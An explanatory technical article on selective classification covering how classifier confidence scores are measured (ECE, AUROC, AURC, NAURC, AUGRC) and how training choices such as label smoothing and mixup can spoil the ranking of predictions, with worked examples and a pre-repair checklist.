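# Repairing a trained classifier's confidence score without retraining

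## Confidence scores, abstention and how their quality is measured

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as a species for a photograph or "normal" or "abnormal" for a cell image. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and they produce a number with every prediction that people read as confidence. This number is useful when someone else can handle the hard cases. For example, if most wrong predictions have low confidence, a hospital can send the low-confidence cases to a pathologist and let the classifier handle the rest. This fails when the errors are among the confident predictions, however accurate the classifier is overall.

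An accurate classifier can still have a poor confidence score. In *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) examined 523 classifiers for ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM, but it never exceeded 95% accuracy, even when it answered only the inputs with the highest confidence. ViT-B/32-SAM stayed above 95% whenever it answered fewer than half of the inputs. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) brought EfficientNet-V2-XL to 98% accuracy on 55.3% of inputs by changing only the formula for its confidence score. Such a change, made after training without altering the network's weights, is called a post-hoc correction.

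### From logits to a prediction and a score

For each input the network's last layer outputs one raw number per class. These are the logits, z₁ to z_C for C classes, and the prediction is the class with the largest one. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

softmax_k(z) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

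If a classifier outputs logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, so the softmax outputs are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest, 0.67, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the default confidence score.

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax outputs, because the extra factor cancels in the division, but multiplying or dividing the logits does. For example, halving logits of 2, 1 and 0 lowers the MSP from 0.67 to 0.51, while the predicted class stays the same. Temperature scaling, the most common post-hoc correction, divides every logit by the same constant. The MSP therefore depends on how large the network makes its logits, and the formula doesn't guarantee that predictions with an MSP of 0.67 are right 67% of the time.

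Any number computed for a prediction, not just the MSP, can serve as its confidence score. The score need not lie between 0 and 1 if it is used to decide when to abstain.

### Abstaining, and Chow's rule

In selective classification, a model answers only when its confidence score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. The remaining inputs go to whatever would have handled them without the classifier, which for Cattelan and Silva is a human specialist or the previous system. They can also go to a slower model, which Gogulapati (2026) mentions alongside human review in *ShiftGuard*. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) point out in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that handling many rejected cases takes time, and that a stricter threshold rejects correct answers along with wrong ones.

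In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the best possible trade-off between errors and abstentions when the true probability of every class, given the input, is known. Chow's rule is to answer with the most probable class if its probability is at least some threshold T, and to abstain otherwise. This is optimal because the largest class probability is the probability that the answer is right. If a system answers one input with a 70% chance of being right and abstains on another with a 90% chance, swapping the two lowers the expected number of errors without changing the number of answers. Such a swap is possible unless the system already answers the inputs it is most likely to get right. So if the softmax outputs were the true class probabilities, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) would be the best possible confidence score.

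*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three goals: minimize the expected loss with a fixed penalty for each abstention, answer as many inputs as possible within a limit on the error rate, or make as few errors as possible while answering a required share of inputs. The best strategy for all three is to abstain when the conditional risk, which is the expected loss of the prediction given the input, is above a cut-off. The proof also covers a fixed, imperfect classifier, which is the situation in any repair. The ideal score is then the true probability that the classifier's prediction is right, or any score that puts the inputs in the same order.

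Real softmax outputs are estimates, and Fumera and colleagues show that errors in them can make the rule fail. In their two-class example, the estimates are too high for one class and too low for the other where the classes overlap. The system then accepts some inputs it should reject and rejects some it should accept, and no single value of T corrects both errors. They therefore used a separate threshold for each predicted class. On optical and radar remote-sensing images of farmland with five kinds of ground cover, this gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at rejection rates up to 20%, although they chose the thresholds on the test data, which biases the comparison in favor of their method.

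### Scale and order

A confidence score has a scale and an order, and either can be right when the other is wrong. The scale is right, or calibrated, when confidence matches accuracy, so that 90% of predictions with confidence 0.9 are correct. The order, also called the ranking, is right when correct predictions score higher than wrong ones.

Galil and colleagues illustrate the difference between calibration and ranking with two imaginary classifiers that predict whether a share will rise, fall or stay the same. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. It is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its errors from its correct predictions. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but it gives 0.6 to every correct prediction and 0.4 to every wrong one. These scores are poorly calibrated, since every prediction marked 0.6 is correct, but they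 rank the predictions perfectly, so a threshold of 0.5 leaves only correct answers.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ_j (n_j / N) × |accuracy in bin j − average confidence in bin j|

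Here n_j is the number of predictions in bin j and N is the total. Model A scores 0. Model B has a gap of 0.4 in both of its occupied bins, so its ECE is 0.4. The number of bins is a free choice. Galil and colleagues use 15, while *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of screening for retinal disease, uses 10. Because ECE takes absolute values, it does not show the direction of the error. Comparing average confidence with accuracy does show it, since a classifier is underconfident if its average confidence is below its accuracy and overconfident if it is above.

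The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the standard measure of how well confidence scores rank predictions. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Model A gets 0.5, which is chance level, and Model B gets 1. In medical papers, the AUROC often measures how well a model separates diseased from healthy cases, which is the classifier's main task. A classifier can do this task very well even when its confidence scores poorly distinguish correct predictions from errors.

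Chow's rule is optimal when the score gives the true probability for every individual input. An ECE of zero requires only that average confidence match accuracy within each bin. Model A meets this weaker condition by giving every input the same score, so its score is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to abstain.

In real systems, confidence scores can also be worse calibrated yet rank predictions better. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) compared a single network with an average of two networks on 917 images of cervical cells. Accuracy hardly differed (96.6% against 97.3%, not significant). The averaged system had worse calibration, with an ECE of 0.034 against 0.025, but ranked its predictions much better. With predictions sorted from most to least confident, it made its first error after 72.8% of the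 images, compared with 18.3% for the single network.

The last two figures should be read with some caution because each depends on the position of one error. The averaged system also missed 14 abnormal samples, compared with 10 for the other system. That difference matters a great deal in screening, but a plain error count does not show it. Still, the ordering advantage appeared in all five splits that Albzour and Lam tested. Choosing between the two systems by ECE would have meant picking the worse one for referral.

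### The risk-coverage curve

For a given confidence threshold, coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is decent, selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold varies.

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, give a typical example using the MSP of a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The network's error rate is 29% at full coverage and about 6% when it answers only the more confident half of the inputs. A score that ranked every error below every correct prediction would bring the error rate to zero at 71% coverage. With a bad score, answering fewer inputs can even raise the risk. Cattelan and Silva found this for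 EfficientNet-V2-XL at low coverage, where the few most confident predictions contained more than their share of errors.

Coverage at a required accuracy is the largest share of inputs the system can answer while meeting that accuracy. It can be read off the curve and is the most natural measure when the requirement is known in advance. Often the requirement is unknown or changes, and a summary of the whole curve is then more useful.

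The usual summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which Geifman and colleagues introduced as a measure of confidence scores. Sort the N predictions from most to least confident, and let R_k be the error rate among the first k. Then

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

A lower AURC is better. Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as the expected selective risk when coverage is chosen uniformly at random.

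### Ten predictions, worked through

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions and gets two wrong, the ones ranked 4th and 10th by confidence. A post-hoc correction moves the error ranked 4th down to 8th. The table gives the selective risk at each coverage level before and after the correction.

| Predictions answered | Errors ranked 4th and 10th | Errors ranked 8th and 10th |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
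| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| **Average (AURC)** | **0.120** | **0.044** |

An AURC of 0.120 means little without something to compare it with. The best possible order puts the two errors in 9th and 10th place, and its AURC is (1/9 + 2/10) / 10 = 0.031. A random order has an expected error rate of 0.2 at every coverage, so its expected AURC is 0.2. The normalised AURC (NAURC), which Cattelan and Silva proposed, measures where a score falls between these two points:

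NAURC = (AURC − AURC of perfect order) / (overall error rate − AURC of perfect order)

Before the correction, this value is (0.1196 − 0.0311) / (0.2 − 0.0311) = 0.52, about halfway between perfect and random. After the correction, it is 0.07. The value can exceed 1 if the confidence score does worse than random.

The AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction in which the correct one ranks higher. Eight correct and two wrong predictions make 16 pairs. Before the correction, three correct predictions rank above the error in 4th place and all eight rank above the error in 10th, so the AUROC is 11/16, or 0.69. The correction moves the first error to 8th place, which raises the count to 15 and the AUROC to 0.94.

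The correction changes no predictions, so accuracy over all inputs stays at 80%. Its practical benefit depends on how accurate the answers must be. If they must be at least 90% accurate, the system can answer three inputs before the correction and seven after it. If 88% is enough, it can answer nine with or without the correction.

The change may not affect ECE. Suppose all ten confidences lie between 0.94 and 0.99 and average 0.96, both before and after the change. With 15 bins, they all fall in one bin, so the ECE is 0.96 − 0.80 = 0.16 regardless of which two predictions are wrong.

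### Comparing classifiers of different accuracy

AURC depends on both the quality of the confidence score and the accuracy of the classifier, so it cannot show on its own whether a score needs repair. Cattelan and Silva give the example of an AURC of 0.05, which a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time gets from a completely random score. A much less accurate classifier, with an error rate of about 30% by the formula below, can get the same AURC from a perfect score. Similarly, stock-market Model A has an AURC of 0.05 and Model B has one of about 0.23, although A's score contains no information and B's orders its predictions perfectly.

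Geifman and colleagues tried to remove the effect of accuracy by subtraction. For a classifier with error rate r on a large sample, the AURC of a perfect order is approximately

r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

The excess AURC is the actual AURC minus the AURC of a perfect order. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) explains it geometrically as the gap between the accuracy of a perfect order and the system's accuracy at each coverage, added up across all coverages.

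A perfect order now has zero excess for every classifier, but the excess of a random score still depends on the error rate r. A random score has an AURC of r, so its excess is −(1 − r) ln(1 − r), which is 0.05 for a classifier with 5% errors and 0.25 for one with 30%. NAURC removes this difference by dividing each classifier's excess by the excess of a random score, which gives Model A a value of 1 and Model B a value of 0.

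Plain AURC is still useful for choosing which of two systems to deploy, because it measures both accuracy and how well the confidence scores rank the predictions, and both matter for that choice. A post-hoc correction that leaves the predictions unchanged also leaves accuracy unchanged, so AURC, excess AURC and NAURC all rank the candidate confidence scores the same way. In that case, NAURC's only advantage is that its value is easier to interpret.

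Even the best curve achievable in advance usually falls short of a NAURC of zero, because zero corresponds to a perfect ordering made with knowledge of which predictions turned out wrong.

### How much a confident error should count

Researchers still disagree about whether AURC penalizes confident errors too heavily. An error at rank k raises the selective risk at every coverage from k onwards, and the increase is largest at low coverage, where there are few answers. In the ten-prediction example, an error in 1st place adds 0.293 to the AURC, about 29 times the 0.010 added by an error in 10th place.

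Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this a flaw. They argue that selective risk is suited to judging how far to trust an answer from a system whose threshold is already set, but that averaging it over all thresholds lets a few errors dominate. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, they found a case in which AURC was better for the system with both lower accuracy and worse ranking. Four confident errors, out of 446, accounted for much of the better system's poor AURC, and the confident errors were on images with ambiguous or incorrect labels. The same objection applies to NAURC, because for a given classifier it is AURC shifted and rescaled.

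Their alternative, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), divides the number of errors among the answers by the number of all inputs instead of by the number answered. An error's weight then falls in even steps down the ranking, and the 29-to-1 ratio becomes 10 to 1. For ordinary error counting AUGRC has a closed form, with a for accuracy:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

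In the worked example it falls from 0.07 to 0.03. The choice of measure can change conclusions. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores by AUGRC instead of AURC, the top three changed on five of six datasets.

The closed form also limits how useful AUGRC is for judging a repair, because when the predictions are fixed, a is constant and AUGRC depends only on AUROC. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, compares two scores from one predictor and notes that AUGRC must rank them exactly as AUROC does, so it cannot serve as an independent check. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) replaces AUGRC with excess AURC, arguing that AUGRC gives too little weight to the confident errors the paper's evaluation is meant to catch.

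Both arguments have merit, and which matters more depends on the labels and the use. If the system will answer only its most confident cases, errors among those cases matter most, so it makes sense to weight them heavily, as AURC does. But if the test labels are unreliable, a few wrong labels near the top of the ranking can change AURC substantially. For a single classifier, reporting NAURC together with AUROC addresses both concerns, since AUGRC would add no information beyond AUROC.

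AUROC and AURC can disagree about which confidence ranking is better. If two of ten answers are wrong and they rank 2nd and 10th by confidence, the AUROC is 0.56 and the AURC is 0.203. If they rank 5th and 6th, the AUROC worsens to 0.50 but the AURC improves to 0.149. The risk-coverage curves cross, so neither ranking is better for every user. A user who can tolerate no errors gets one answer from the first ranking and four from the second. A user who can accept 12% errors gets nine from the first and still only four from the second. When the measures conflict like this, it makes sense to compare the curves near the coverage or accuracy the system will have to meet.

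### Conventions that change the numbers

AURC values are comparable only if they are computed the same way. Some measure the area under the whole curve, while others stop early. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier result on language models, but the original work did not state its range. One clue suggested that the area stopped at 73.7% coverage, but another was hard to reconcile with that, so the reproduction computed the area both ways.

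Tied scores cause a similar problem. If fifty predictions share the same confidence, the result can depend on their order in the file. Gogulapati avoids this by using the expected error rate under a random order within each tied group. Ties are not rare, because a highly confident network can produce many MSP values that the computer rounds to exactly 1.

Selective risk also depends on the choice of loss. Counting errors treats every mistake alike, which the cervical screening results showed to be a limitation. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) explains that selective risk works just as well with other losses, so a missed abnormality could count for more than a false alarm. AUROC can't weight mistakes this way because it only distinguishes right predictions from wrong ones.

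Even with a good AURC or AUROC, setting a threshold takes labelled examples and some allowance for chance, because an error rate measured on a few hundred answers may be low by luck. Gogulapati chose thresholds for a CIFAR-10 classifier using a statistical upper bound on the error rate, with a target of 5% and 1,000 labelled images. With the best rule, the classifier answered 84.8% of the test images and got 2.05% of those wrong. The error rate was below the 5% target because 1,000 examples were too few to certify a looser threshold, which would have let the classifier answer more images.

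## Finding out what is wrong with the score

A selective classifier can fall short in three ways: it makes too many errors, its confidence scores are on the wrong scale, or they are in the wrong order. Too many errors call for better training or more data, and a wrong scale calls for calibration. Only a wrong order requires a score that ranks the predictions differently.

### Separating errors, scale and order

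Accuracy is the first thing to check because it limits what any confidence score can achieve. If a classifier has accuracy a and the answers it gives must be at least s accurate, it can answer at most a/s of its inputs, even if the score ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. For example, a classifier that is 80% accurate can answer at most 84% of its inputs at 95% accuracy. If the application needs it to answer 90%, a new confidence score won't help because the classifier isn't accurate enough.

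EfficientNet-V2-XL, at 85.6% accuracy, is accurate enough to answer 87% of its inputs at 98% accuracy if its confidence score ranked every correct prediction above every wrong one. With the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the score, it can't reach 98% accuracy, whatever share of inputs it answers.

AURC similarly splits into the part that would remain with a perfect order and the excess from an imperfect order. The table shows both parts for four ImageNet classifiers. They are calculated from the formula given earlier for a perfect order and the accuracy and NAURC that Cattelan and Silva measured for each classifier with the MSP.

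| Classifier | Accuracy | AURC left by a perfect order | Excess AURC | NAURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 0.112 | 0.072 | 0.223 |
| VGG16 | 71.6% | 0.045 | 0.044 | 0.184 |
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | 85.6% | 0.011 | 0.059 | 0.440 |
| ViT-L/16-384 | 87.1% | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.147 |

AlexNet gets 43% of the images wrong, and a perfect ordering of its predictions would remove about two-fifths of its AURC. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, a perfect ordering would remove more than four-fifths. VGG16 is an older network and 14 percentage points less accurate than EfficientNet-V2-XL, but it orders its predictions far better.

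Comparing average confidence with accuracy reveals a wrong scale, which this table doesn't show. The scale can also change while the order stays nearly the same, as Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*. They trained a ResNet110 network on CIFAR-100 with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already gets right with high confidence. Compared with ordinary training, the ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.057, but the AUROC hardly moved (0.849 before, 0.846 after). Focal loss made the confidence percentages more accurate but no more useful for choosing which predictions to send to a human.

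NAURC can be high even when the score is not at fault. Suppose every input has an 80% chance of being classified correctly, and nothing about the input reveals more. Then every score does as badly as a random one, so NAURC is 1.

Rabanser and Papernot deal with this by breaking up the gap between a system's accuracy and that of a perfect order. They bound the gap at each coverage by a sum of five terms: noise in the labels, the classifier's shortfall against the best possible classifier, ranking error, sampling error, and a remainder for imperfect training and changes in the data. The ranking error at coverage c is

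(accuracy on the share c of inputs with the highest true chance of being right) − (accuracy on the share c that the score accepts)

Ranking error is the only one of the five that a new score for the same classifier can reduce. It can't be computed directly on real data, because nobody knows the true chance that each prediction is right. Rabanser and Papernot suggest training a second model to predict whether the classifier is right. If this model picks out errors no better than the existing score does, there is probably little ranking error to remove. If it does better, the ranking can be improved, though perhaps only with information from inside the network that the logits don't contain.

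The terms also affect each other. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found a larger gap for a small convolutional network than for ResNet-18 or WideResNet-50. Some of the difference may come from their measure, excess AURC, which depends on accuracy. But more accurate classifiers also tend to be better at separating their correct predictions from their errors. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that this makes it hard to attribute a gap to one cause.

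### The survey of 523 classifiers

Galil and colleagues took their 523 ImageNet classifiers from the public collections Torchvision and timm, and used the MSP as each classifier's confidence score. AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. Accuracy was almost no guide to AUROC. The rank correlation between them was 0.03, on a scale from −1 (they rank the classifiers in opposite orders) to 1 (they rank them in the same order).

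Strong patterns within families of similar networks don't show up in that figure. Among 31 vision transformers (ViTs), the more accurate ones also tended to rank their predictions better (a correlation of 0.84). Among 15 EfficientNet-V2 models, the more accurate ones tended to rank worse (−0.70). Calibration predicted ranking quality somewhat better than accuracy did, but not reliably. Classifiers with lower ECE tended to have higher AUROC (−0.44), but in one family, XCiT, the relation was strongly reversed.

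EfficientNet-V2-XL, whose error rate never fell below 5%, had the lowest AUROC of all. Cattelan and Silva report that ViT-L/16-384, the best ranker in the survey, reaches a 2% error rate while answering 61.9% of inputs, and ViT-B/32-SAM reaches it while answering 36.2%. A weak classifier with a decent score has a high error rate at full coverage, but the rate keeps falling as coverage is reduced. If the curve of error rate against coverage flattens out well above zero, or turns back up as EfficientNet-V2-XL's does, some of the most confident predictions are wrong.

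Galil and colleagues had less success finding out why. They compared pairs of models that differed in only one aspect of training. The most reliable improvement came from knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. It raised AUROC in nearly every pair, even when the teacher ranked its own predictions poorly. Pretraining on a larger dataset did little. Some training recipes for vision transformers gave excellent scores and others gave mediocre ones. A comparison of their settings left batch size as the only possible explanation, but Galil and colleagues thought the batch sizes differed too little to explain the gap.

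### Label smoothing

The best-supported cause of a bad order is label smoothing, a common way of making a classifier slightly more accurate. Ordinary training uses a target of 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing mixes this target with a uniform distribution to stop the network from fitting the training labels too closely. With K classes and a smoothing level α, the labelled class gets 1 − α + α/K and every other class gets α/K. For α = 0.1 and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the targets are 0.9001 and 0.0001.

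Zhu and colleagues had found that smoothing made errors harder to detect, but they tested only one smoothing level, and only on convolutional image networks. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, ViT-S-16, on ImageNet several times each, varying only the smoothing level α. They did the same with DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network must classify every pixel. They excluded other techniques that alter the training labels and used the MSP as the score throughout.

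Smoothing made the order worse on both datasets, and stronger smoothing did more damage. It often lowered the error rate slightly at full coverage, which is why people use it, but the advantage disappeared as coverage fell. When Xia and colleagues required an error rate of 1% on ImageNet, every smoothed model had coverage close to zero. In one Cityscapes scene, two versions of the network both labelled part of a pavement as road. The version without smoothing gave this label much lower confidence than its other predictions, while the smoothed version gave it extremely high confidence.

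Xia and colleagues found the same effect outside large image models, in a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, in recurrent networks classifying film reviews, and in small networks on two tables of customer data. It was weaker on the customer data, where the curves were also imprecise because the classifiers made so few errors.

All this is good evidence that label smoothing can break a score, but the evidence that it broke the scores in the survey is more circumstantial. Xia and colleagues looked through the training code of several poor rankers and found label smoothing in EfficientNet-V2, ConvNeXt, Swin and DeiT, among others. Some of the papers that introduced these models don't mention it, because it is so routine on ImageNet. But many of these recipes also use mixup, another technique that alters the labels, so smoothing may not be the only thing that broke EfficientNet-V2-XL's score.

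### Why smoothing disturbs the order

Smoothing's effect on the order of predictions is surprising, because a network that learned the smoothed targets perfectly would keep the order the same. Its output for a class with true probability q would be (1 − α)q + α/K, which is lower than q for any likely class but still rises with q. Xia and colleagues trace the problem to networks fitting some inputs much better than others.

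Their argument rests on the gradient, which is the slope of the training loss with respect to each logit. Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient, so a positive gradient pushes the logit down. For targets t₁ to t_K that sum to one, the standard loss is

L = −Σ_k t_k log softmax_k(z) = log Σ_j exp(z_j) − Σ_k t_k z_k

and its gradient with respect to logit k is

∂L/∂z_k = softmax_k(z) − t_k

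Now let q_k be the true probability of class k for a given input. Averaged over the labels that such an input could have, the ordinary target is q_k and the smoothed target is (1 − α)q_k + α/K. Subtracting the ordinary gradient from the smoothed one gives the extra gradient due to smoothing:

[softmax_k(z) − (1 − α)q_k − α/K] − [softmax_k(z) − q_k] = αq_k − α/K

For the predicted class, q_k is the chance that the prediction is right. Writing P_error for the chance that it is wrong, the extra gradient on the largest logit is

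α(1 − P_error) − α/K

With α = 0.1 and K = 1,000, the extra gradient is 0.095 − 0.0001, or about 0.095, if P_error is 0.05, and about 0.040 if P_error is 0.6. The softmax output has cancelled, so the extra gradient doesn't depend on how confident the network currently is. If two predictions with these values of P_error have the same MSP, smoothing pushes down the logit of the one that is probably right more than twice as hard as that of the one that is probably wrong. The likely error therefore moves up the ranking relative to the likely correct answer. The extra gradient is also proportional to α, and the formula has no term for the architecture, which fits the finding that stronger smoothing does more harm across different architectures.

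The term α/K plays no part in this, because it raises all the logits equally and so leaves the softmax outputs unchanged.

The effect on the other logits makes the problem worse. Suppose the prediction with P_error = 0.6 has a rival class whose true probability is 0.5. The extra gradient is 0.050 on the rival and 0.040 on the predicted class, so smoothing tends to widen the predicted class's lead over the rival, even though the prediction is probably wrong. For the prediction with P_error = 0.05, no rival can have a true probability above 0.05, so the extra gradient on a rival is at most 0.005, compared with 0.095 on the predicted class, and the lead shrinks.

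The difference is larger with actual labels than with averages. Smoothing adds α − α/K, which is 0.0999 here, to the gradient on the largest logit when the network's prediction for a training example matches the label. When the prediction doesn't match, it adds −α/K, or −0.0001.

This explains the direction of a push during training, but not where training ends up. Xia and colleagues therefore checked two consequences on images the networks had not seen. The first is that errors should have larger logits than correct predictions with the same MSP. They did in the smoothed networks, while in the ordinary ones the two groups looked much alike. This difference makes a repair possible, because a score that normalises the logits can use their size to give the errors lower confidence.

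The second consequence is that smoothing should do the most harm on inputs the network fits badly. To test this, they mixed 40,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs with 50,889 drawings of the same classes from ImageNet-Sketch. They then looked at the 9,088 images, 10% of the mixture, that each network was most confident about. The last column below combines their counts for photographs and drawings.

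| Network | Smoothing α | Errors on accepted photographs | Errors on accepted sketches | Errors on all accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 1.2% | 6.4% | 1.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 2.3% | 17.8% | 5.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.2 | 3.3% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.3 | 3.8% | 27.4% | 10.0% |
| ViT-S-16 | 0 | 1.1% | 6.3% | 1.4% |
| ViT-S-16 | 0.1 | 1.9% | 11.9% | 2.9% |
| ViT-S-16 | 0.2 | 2.5% | 13.9% | 3.9% |
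| ViT-S-16 | 0.3 | 3.3% | 20.0% | 6.0% |

Even the mildest smoothing nearly tripled the ResNet-50's error rate on the images with the highest confidence scores. The smoothed networks also accepted more sketches. For the ResNet-50, the number of sketches among the accepted images rose from 1,148 without smoothing to 2,362 at α = 0.3. The vision transformer shows the same pattern, but less strongly.

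### Underconfident models and overconfident errors

Cattelan and Silva applied a range of post-hoc corrections to 84 ImageNet classifiers. At least one correction gave a worthwhile gain over the maximum softmax probability (MSP) for 58 of the classifiers, and none did for the other 26.

The classifiers with repairable scores tended to have more moderate confidences, while those that gave many of their predictions an MSP above 0.999 tended to have good scores already. EfficientNet-V2-XL and WideResNet50-2, two of the clearest cases of a broken score, were both underconfident. These results went against the first hypothesis, which was that the repairable classifiers would be overconfident. That hypothesis was reasonable because developers usually tune networks for accuracy rather than good probabilities, and earlier work had shown that such networks can end up with inflated logits and excessive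 confidence.

Underconfidence can't be the whole explanation for a bad order, though, because it concerns only the scale of the scores. Raising every MSP to the thousandth power would turn a confidence of 0.99 into 0.00004 without changing the order. Xia and colleagues make this objection to Cattelan and Silva's account, arguing that an explanation has to show how correct and wrong predictions are affected differently. Label smoothing lowers confidence in general, which makes the classifier underconfident, but it lowers it unevenly between correct and wrong predictions, which spoils the order. On this view, underconfidence often accompanies a bad order but doesn't cause it. Cattelan and Silva themselves named label smoothing and mixup as possible causes.

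Xia and colleagues' claim that label smoothing causes overconfidence need not contradict the other paper, because they don't use the word in the calibration sense. They call a prediction overconfident when its confidence is high relative to the others although it is likely to be wrong. In the calibration sense, a classifier is overconfident when its average confidence exceeds its accuracy. A classifier can therefore be underconfident in the calibration sense and still make predictions that Xia and colleagues would call overconfident. Suppose it makes nine correct predictions with a confidence of 0.6 and one wrong prediction with a confidence of 0.7. Its average confidence is 0.61 and its accuracy is 0.9, so it is badly underconfident, but Xia and colleagues would call its one error overconfident because that error ranks highest.

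Someone who reads "overconfident" may lower all the confidences. In this example, that would make the scale worse and would not correct the error.

### Mixup and other training recipes

Mixup trains the network on blends of two examples. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) defines the blended input as λx_a + (1 − λ)x_b and the blended target as λy_a + (1 − λ)y_b, where x_a and x_b are the inputs, y_a and y_b are their labels, and λ is a mixing weight. For example, a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog has a target of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog.

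Zhu and colleagues tested mixup with three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, training each three times. On CIFAR-10, mixup lowered the AUROC of all three, for example from 0.901 to 0.862 for ResNet110. Label smoothing lowered ResNet110's AUROC further, to 0.814. AURC rose from 0.0095 with ordinary training to 0.0163 with mixup and 0.0259 with label smoothing.

The case against mixup is much weaker on CIFAR-100. AUROC fell by less than 0.01 for all three networks, and AURC improved for two of them because the gain in accuracy outweighed the slightly worse ranking. Someone choosing between two finished systems on this dataset would take the one trained with mixup. Zhu and colleagues also report that these techniques did harm on ImageNet with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

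None of these studies contains a derivation for mixup like the one for label smoothing. Xia and colleagues leave it to future work, and their formula doesn't carry over directly because mixup changes the inputs as well as the labels. Zhu and colleagues give a looser explanation for the whole group of techniques, which is that holding down confidence on every example erases information about which examples are hard.

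Distillation, like label smoothing, replaces the 0s and 1s with intermediate values, yet Galil and colleagues found that it improved the order, so soft targets are not harmful in themselves. The difference may be that a teacher's outputs vary from image to image and can indicate which images are ambiguous, while label smoothing spreads the same amount over the other classes every time. This explanation is a guess, and Galil and colleagues list the benefit of distillation as an open question.

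Galil and colleagues' survey lists seven training recipes for vision transformers, three with excellent scores and four without. According to the list, all three successful recipes used label smoothing, which would count against the smoothing explanation, but Xia and colleagues could not confirm this from the original papers and code. One of the four unsuccessful recipes did not use smoothing. All four unsuccessful recipes used CutMix, and none of the successful ones did. CutMix is a relative of mixup that pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels to match. Galil and colleagues dismissed elaborate augmentation because the best recipes did not use it. That rules it out as the reason for the good scores, but it could still be the reason for the bad ones. With only seven recipes, which differ in many other ways, including batch size, this is just a lead worth testing.

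Attribution is still difficult in more recent work. Rabanser and Papernot point out that mixup, focal loss and similar techniques change both accuracy and the order of the scores, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the two effects. The label-smoothing result is better supported than the others because it has a controlled experiment, a mechanism and a check of that mechanism on new data.

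### What to check before attempting a repair

The following checks need only the logits and labels for examples the classifier did not train on, plus the training code if available. The easiest and most decisive checks come first.

1. Count the errors. A classifier that is 98% accurate makes about ten errors on 500 examples, and the position of one or two of them can decide whether its score looks good or bad. Get more data before going further.
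2. Divide the accuracy by the accuracy that the answers must have. If the result is below the coverage the application needs, no confidence score will be enough.
3. Plot the risk-coverage curve for the MSP. A floor well above zero, or a rise towards low coverage, suggests a wrong order. A curve that falls steadily from a high starting point suggests a weak classifier.
4. Look at the most confident errors by hand. If the labels are ambiguous or incorrect, as in the CIFAR-10 case from Traub and colleagues, the score may be fine.
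5. Compare average confidence with accuracy, and see how many predictions have an MSP above 0.999. Underconfidence with few extreme values is the profile of the classifiers that Cattelan and Silva could repair. If most values are extreme, the MSP may already be about as good as the logits allow.
6. Search the training code for label smoothing, mixup and CutMix. The paper that introduced the model may not mention them.
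7. Group the predictions by MSP, in bands about 0.05 wide, and compare the largest logit of the correct and wrong predictions within each band. If the wrong ones have clearly larger logits, the network's outputs contain information about its errors that the MSP discards.

The last check is the most specific, since it tests for the pattern that label smoothing leaves behind. A negative result is weaker evidence, because a classifier can rank its predictions poorly for other reasons. Trying a correction on held-out data takes little effort and is still the surest way to find out whether it helps.

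## Temperature scaling and when it reorders predictions

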